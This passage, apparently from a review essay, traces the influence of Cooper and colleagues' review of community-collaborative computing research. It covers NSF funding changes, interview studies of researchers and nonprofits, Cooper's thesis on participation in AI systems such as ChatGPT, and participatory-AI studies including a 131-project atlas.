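They also want universities to provide seed grants for building relationships and to consider evidence from communities when deciding on promotions. Promotion committees already look at software and patents, so there is a precedent for counting more than papers and grants. These recommendations answer some of the review's questions, but the review may not have prompted them. Cooper and colleagues note that similar concerns had existed in participatory research for decades.

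The US National Science Foundation (NSF) was already doing part of this before the review appeared. Cooper and colleagues cite its Smart and Connected Communities program, which encouraged researchers to define challenges with community stakeholders. According to Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter (2025), in *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, the program made 560 awards worth about $301.8 million between 2016 and 2025. Its last call for proposals, NSF's *Smart and Connected Communities (S&CC)*, required this joint work. It also offered one-year development grants of up to $150,000 for teams to build collaborations and refine their research questions before applying for a larger grant. These grants come close to the funding Cooper and colleagues had in mind, although teams still had to use the year to prepare another proposal.

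In July 2025, NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) replaced that call. NSF merged the program with its research on cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with physical processes, and created a track for "community-inspired" research. In their slides for applicants, Dubey and colleagues say that partnerships "must help shape the research questions" and that engagement has to be more than outreach. They also say that NSF will no longer enforce the requirements of the earlier calls. NSF has replaced the separate development grants with a single class of project, funded at up to $1 million for up to four years, though it says it also welcomes smaller projects.

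NSF has also broadened its definition of a community. The old program required a geographical area, such as a neighborhood or tribal region, while the new track also accepts groups of stakeholders. Gigax's *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research* gives infrastructure operators and emergency responders as examples. These groups may well need better technology, but they have little in common with most communities in the review's corpus.

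Federally recognized Tribal Nations can now apply for funding, which is a step towards the workshop's goal of getting money directly to communities. Overall, though, NSF still expects communities to help define research questions but has dropped the grants designed to give them time to do it. It is unclear whether computing conferences have created the publication tracks for long-term results that Cooper and colleagues suggested.

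## How has later research on computing and AI used the review?

OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, counted 87 citations of the review by April 2026, or about 22 a year. These include papers that use the review's umbrella term, papers that build on its findings and papers that only list it among earlier work, all counted equally. In HCI, some researchers have adopted the term and looked more closely at the practices it describes. The review appears to have had little direct influence on participatory AI, which involves users or affected people in developing or governing AI systems.

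### Asking the researchers

In *Research and/as Relation*, Tang and Ghoshal (2025) use the term CCA and credit Cooper and colleagues with coining it. They held loosely guided interviews, averaging 54 minutes, with 18 researchers from computing departments and information schools in the United States and the United Kingdom, including seven doctoral students and three tenured professors. They analyzed the interviews using reflexive thematic analysis, as Cooper and colleagues had in their review.

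They adopted the review's name but not its criteria, and relied on researchers to identify their own work as community-collaborative. Thirteen of the 18 researchers had worked with a community organization as a thought partner or co-investigator. But three described studying organizations where they already volunteered, and two of these had tried to involve the organizers in the research and found that few were interested. Such projects would hardly meet the review's definition, which requires community members to be co-researchers throughout. Later work that uses the term "CCA" may therefore not apply the same standard.

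The interviews provide some of the direct evidence that the review lacked on how academic incentives affect projects. One assistant professor said that colleagues mistake community work for "service", which counts for little in academic careers. Another expected a tenure committee to ignore work for community partners that did not lead to papers. A doctoral candidate described publishing only a small part of several years of work, perhaps just the technical part. This account also supports the review's warning that papers may leave out much of a collaboration.

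Some departments assess community researchers by different measures, and the interviewees who felt supported consistently mentioned senior colleagues who used similar methods. One university has centers whose staff get to know local people and introduce them to researchers. The centers also have some grant money to start partnerships. Cooper and colleagues wanted funders to provide similar support for early work. However, Tang and Ghoshal often sought out researchers who seemed motivated by social justice, and found many through acquaintances. Their study shows how academic pressures can affect such people, but not how many computing researchers experience them.

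The interviews complicate the review's finding that researchers rarely share control of data analysis. Some interviewees said their partners had no time for a larger role or little interest in academic work. One postdoctoral researcher therefore analyses the data in two rounds. First, community members discuss what the data mean and decide what to do about it. The researcher then analyses the data separately for publication, which sometimes refines or contradicts the group's conclusions. If the paper describes only the second round, a reviewer would reasonably conclude that the researcher worked alone.

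Tang and Ghoshal did not interview the community partners, so the partners' lack of interest is known only from researchers' reports. Their interest may also depend on what the analysis is for. People who don't care about a journal article may care a great deal about what the data imply for their neighborhood. One professor's partners checked a draft, changed whom it criticized, and later sent the paper to funders and politicians. Another researcher's partners led interviews and helped with analysis and writing. Dickinson and colleagues (2025), who also cite the review, study joint data analysis with community researchers.

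Tang and Ghoshal differ most from the review in how they think about relationships. HCI researchers often call relationship building "the work before the work", a phrase that Le Dantec and Fox introduced in 2015 to draw attention to the effort involved. Tang and Ghoshal worry that the phrase now suggests a division between relationships and research. They draw on Édouard Glissant, a Martinican thinker who described identity as extending through relationships with others, and argue that research is itself a way of relating to people. On this view, a relationship can be a result of a project as well as a condition for it. One interviewee considered it an achievement that community members who had never greeted each other became friends.

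Research can also damage a relationship. One interviewee studied an organization they had long belonged to, hoping the joy of membership would offset the stress of a dissertation, but the stress made membership less enjoyable. Another stopped working with an educational organization after realizing that their project reduced the staff's paperwork but also supported a system that tracked behavioral data and defined disabilities in ways the researcher found oppressive. Paperwork was a real problem for the staff, but solving it did not necessarily help the people they served. Conflicts like these would not show up in the review's count of teams that recruited through organizations.

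Erete, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Equitable Community-Industry Collaborations*, approached the subject from the community side. Their study cites the review, and Lauren Wilcox is an author of both. They held design workshops with 18 people from community-based nonprofits that had collaborated with technology companies. Four things shaped the participants' experience:

- Differences between the two sides' cultural and organizational norms.
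- "Setting the table" for the collaboration.
- The dynamics of the relationship during the project.
- Its emotional qualities.

The study extends the discussion beyond universities, where most of the debate about grants and tenure takes place. It also lets nonprofit staff judge the companies. But nonprofit staff and the people they serve may want different things, as the case of the educational organization suggests. Erete and colleagues recommend reflective practices to make collaborations more equitable, but as with the review's similar advice to researchers, much would depend on whether the more powerful partner acts on what it learns.

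### From community projects to ChatGPT

Cooper himself applied the review's questions to AI in his 2025 thesis, which addresses the concern about participation-washing. This means involving people so that a project looks participatory, without giving them real influence. The review is one of the thesis's four studies and provides the history. The other three move from studying people who arrange participation to studying systems whose users may never meet a developer.

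For the second study, Cooper interviewed "participation brokers", who turn what participants know into something that machine-learning developers can use. Suppose a woman explains at length why speech-recognition software misunderstands her family, but the developers need labelled recordings. A broker has to decide how much of her explanation to pass on and in what form. Cooper and his supervisor, Alexandra Zafiroglu, released a paper on brokers, *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, in 2024. The study adds a step that the review's categories don't capture well. Participants' knowledge may change before it reaches the developers, even if they speak freely and a broker listens carefully.

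The third study is about the feedback features of large language models. Cooper combined a survey with an analysis of affordances, the actions that an interface makes easy, difficult or impossible. He found that the feedback features limit what users can contribute. For example, users can click a thumbs-down button to object to an answer, but they have no say in what the developer does with the objection and can't use the button to find other people with the same complaint.

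In the fourth study, Cooper examined three disruptive events around ChatGPT and concluded that individual participation is poorly suited to collective concerns. For instance, teachers might each rate the chatbot's answers, but their ratings would not settle how schools should respond to students using it for homework. The teachers would need a way to raise that question together, because it concerns the use of the system as a whole.

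Cooper argues from the four studies that participation changes from "relational" to "procedural" as machine-learning systems scale. Roughly, people in a relational project get to know one another and can renegotiate the work, while people in a procedural one give input through a fixed channel. The ARORA team, for example, could drop an idea when its board members objected. A company with millions of users can't consult each of them this way, so it gives everyone the same form or button.

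Cooper attributes the change to incentives and interfaces as well as numbers. Academic and corporate incentives already favor technical expertise over what participants know about their own circumstances. When an interface also determines how people participate, it mainly serves the organization's interest in collecting data and prevents users from acting collectively. A company may therefore receive far more feedback than a community project while giving the people who provide it less influence.

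The argument is plausible, but it rests on comparing different settings. The thesis combines a literature review, interviews, a study of interfaces and an analysis of public events, none of which tracks a single system as it grows from a few users to millions. Some of the difference between settings may come from who runs the system and why, since a small company could offer only a thumbs-down button and a large one could pay for a standing council of users.

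Cooper's proposals depend on the kind of system. For projects with a particular community, he repeats the review's call to change funding and publishing, and wants brokers to become advocates for the community's interests. For large systems, he develops the review's idea that communities should be able to challenge technology. He wants groups that form around shared concerns about language models to contest how companies develop the models, where people use them, and what they produce. He thinks more feedback through existing channels could entrench the current imbalance of power.

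Cooper is now a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, where he works on human-AI interaction and AI governance with a focus on mental health, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026).

### Who decides in participatory AI?

Research on participatory AI has built largely on papers other than the review. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues argued that participation should turn designers and users into co-designers and co-creators. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues showed that projects vary substantially in how much agency they give participants. Three studies from 2025 and 2026, on recruitment, justice and the mapping of projects, cite both papers.

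The recruitment study, *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), cites Cooper and Zafiroglu's work on brokers but not the 2022 review. The mapping study, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), cites neither. Where their results resemble the review's, the two studies are therefore unlikely to have simply repeated its conclusions, though they draw on some of the same traditions of participatory research.

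Kim and colleagues examined 37 AI projects and interviewed five AI researchers. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants did in five. In others, the two groups overlapped or the papers were unclear. That participants started so few is broadly in line with the review's finding on who identified the problem, but the two results are not directly comparable because starting recruitment is different from choosing a problem. The AI projects also include some that Cooper and colleagues would have excluded, such as ImageNet, a large image collection that crowd workers helped to label.

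Kim and colleagues also found that the published accounts of 20 of the 37 projects did not explain how researchers had recruited at least one of the groups involved. Interviewees gave much more detail, including about failed approaches to potential partners. Two described teams in which technical researchers worked largely apart from the people responsible for community engagement. The people building a model can therefore have little contact with a community even when the project as a whole has a lot.

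Three of the five interviewees said that nonprofit partners had stopped using the algorithms built for them. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. Some partners still benefited, for example through funding or better data collection. These accounts add to the review's concern about what happens after a project ends, though five interviews are too few to show how often partners stop using such systems.

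Mushkani assembled a larger collection, an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. To qualify, a project needed a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about the AI system. Mushkani recorded the stages at which participation took place, and a project could count under several:

| Stage of the AI project | Projects with participation (of 131) | Share |
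|---|---:|---:|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The atlas's higher figure for problem formulation doesn't show that AI researchers are more willing than other computing researchers to let communities set the agenda. In the review, researchers relied on communities to identify the problem in only 30% of papers, but part of the difference comes from what each study counted. People can help formulate a problem even if researchers chose the subject, and the review's 30% leaves such cases out. Mushkani also excluded projects without documented influence on decisions, and 39 of the 131 projects in the atlas were community-led.

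The low figures for model training and development are closer to the review's 9% for shared data analysis. Training a model differs from interpreting interviews or survey data, but both depend on specialist skills, and participation in both is rare.

Mushkani warns against treating the atlas as a census. He searched mainly in English and German, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. He graded the evidence for each project, gave 98 the top grade, and marked 24 as candidates for further review. Many of those 24 concern public policy or oversight, where it is harder to tell whether people influenced an AI system or only took part in a discussion about it.

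Drawing on earlier research, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) write in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* that most participatory AI is performative. They say that people mainly give input on separate details of a system while others make the key design decisions, sometimes before the participants arrive. Like Cooper and colleagues, they see a conflict between the local knowledge that participation produces and AI models intended to work everywhere. Their own review covers HCI research on participatory AI and justice, and they chose to learn from good practice instead of looking for gaps, so it does not measure how common performative participation is.

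Their account and the atlas can both be right. People may help formulate a problem without being able to reject the proposed system, and a governance board may discuss a system without being able to stop it. Counting the stages at which people took part doesn't distinguish these cases from real control. Mushkani proposes a minimum documentation standard that would help, under which each project would state the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced and how. This resembles the fuller reporting that Cooper and colleagues called for.
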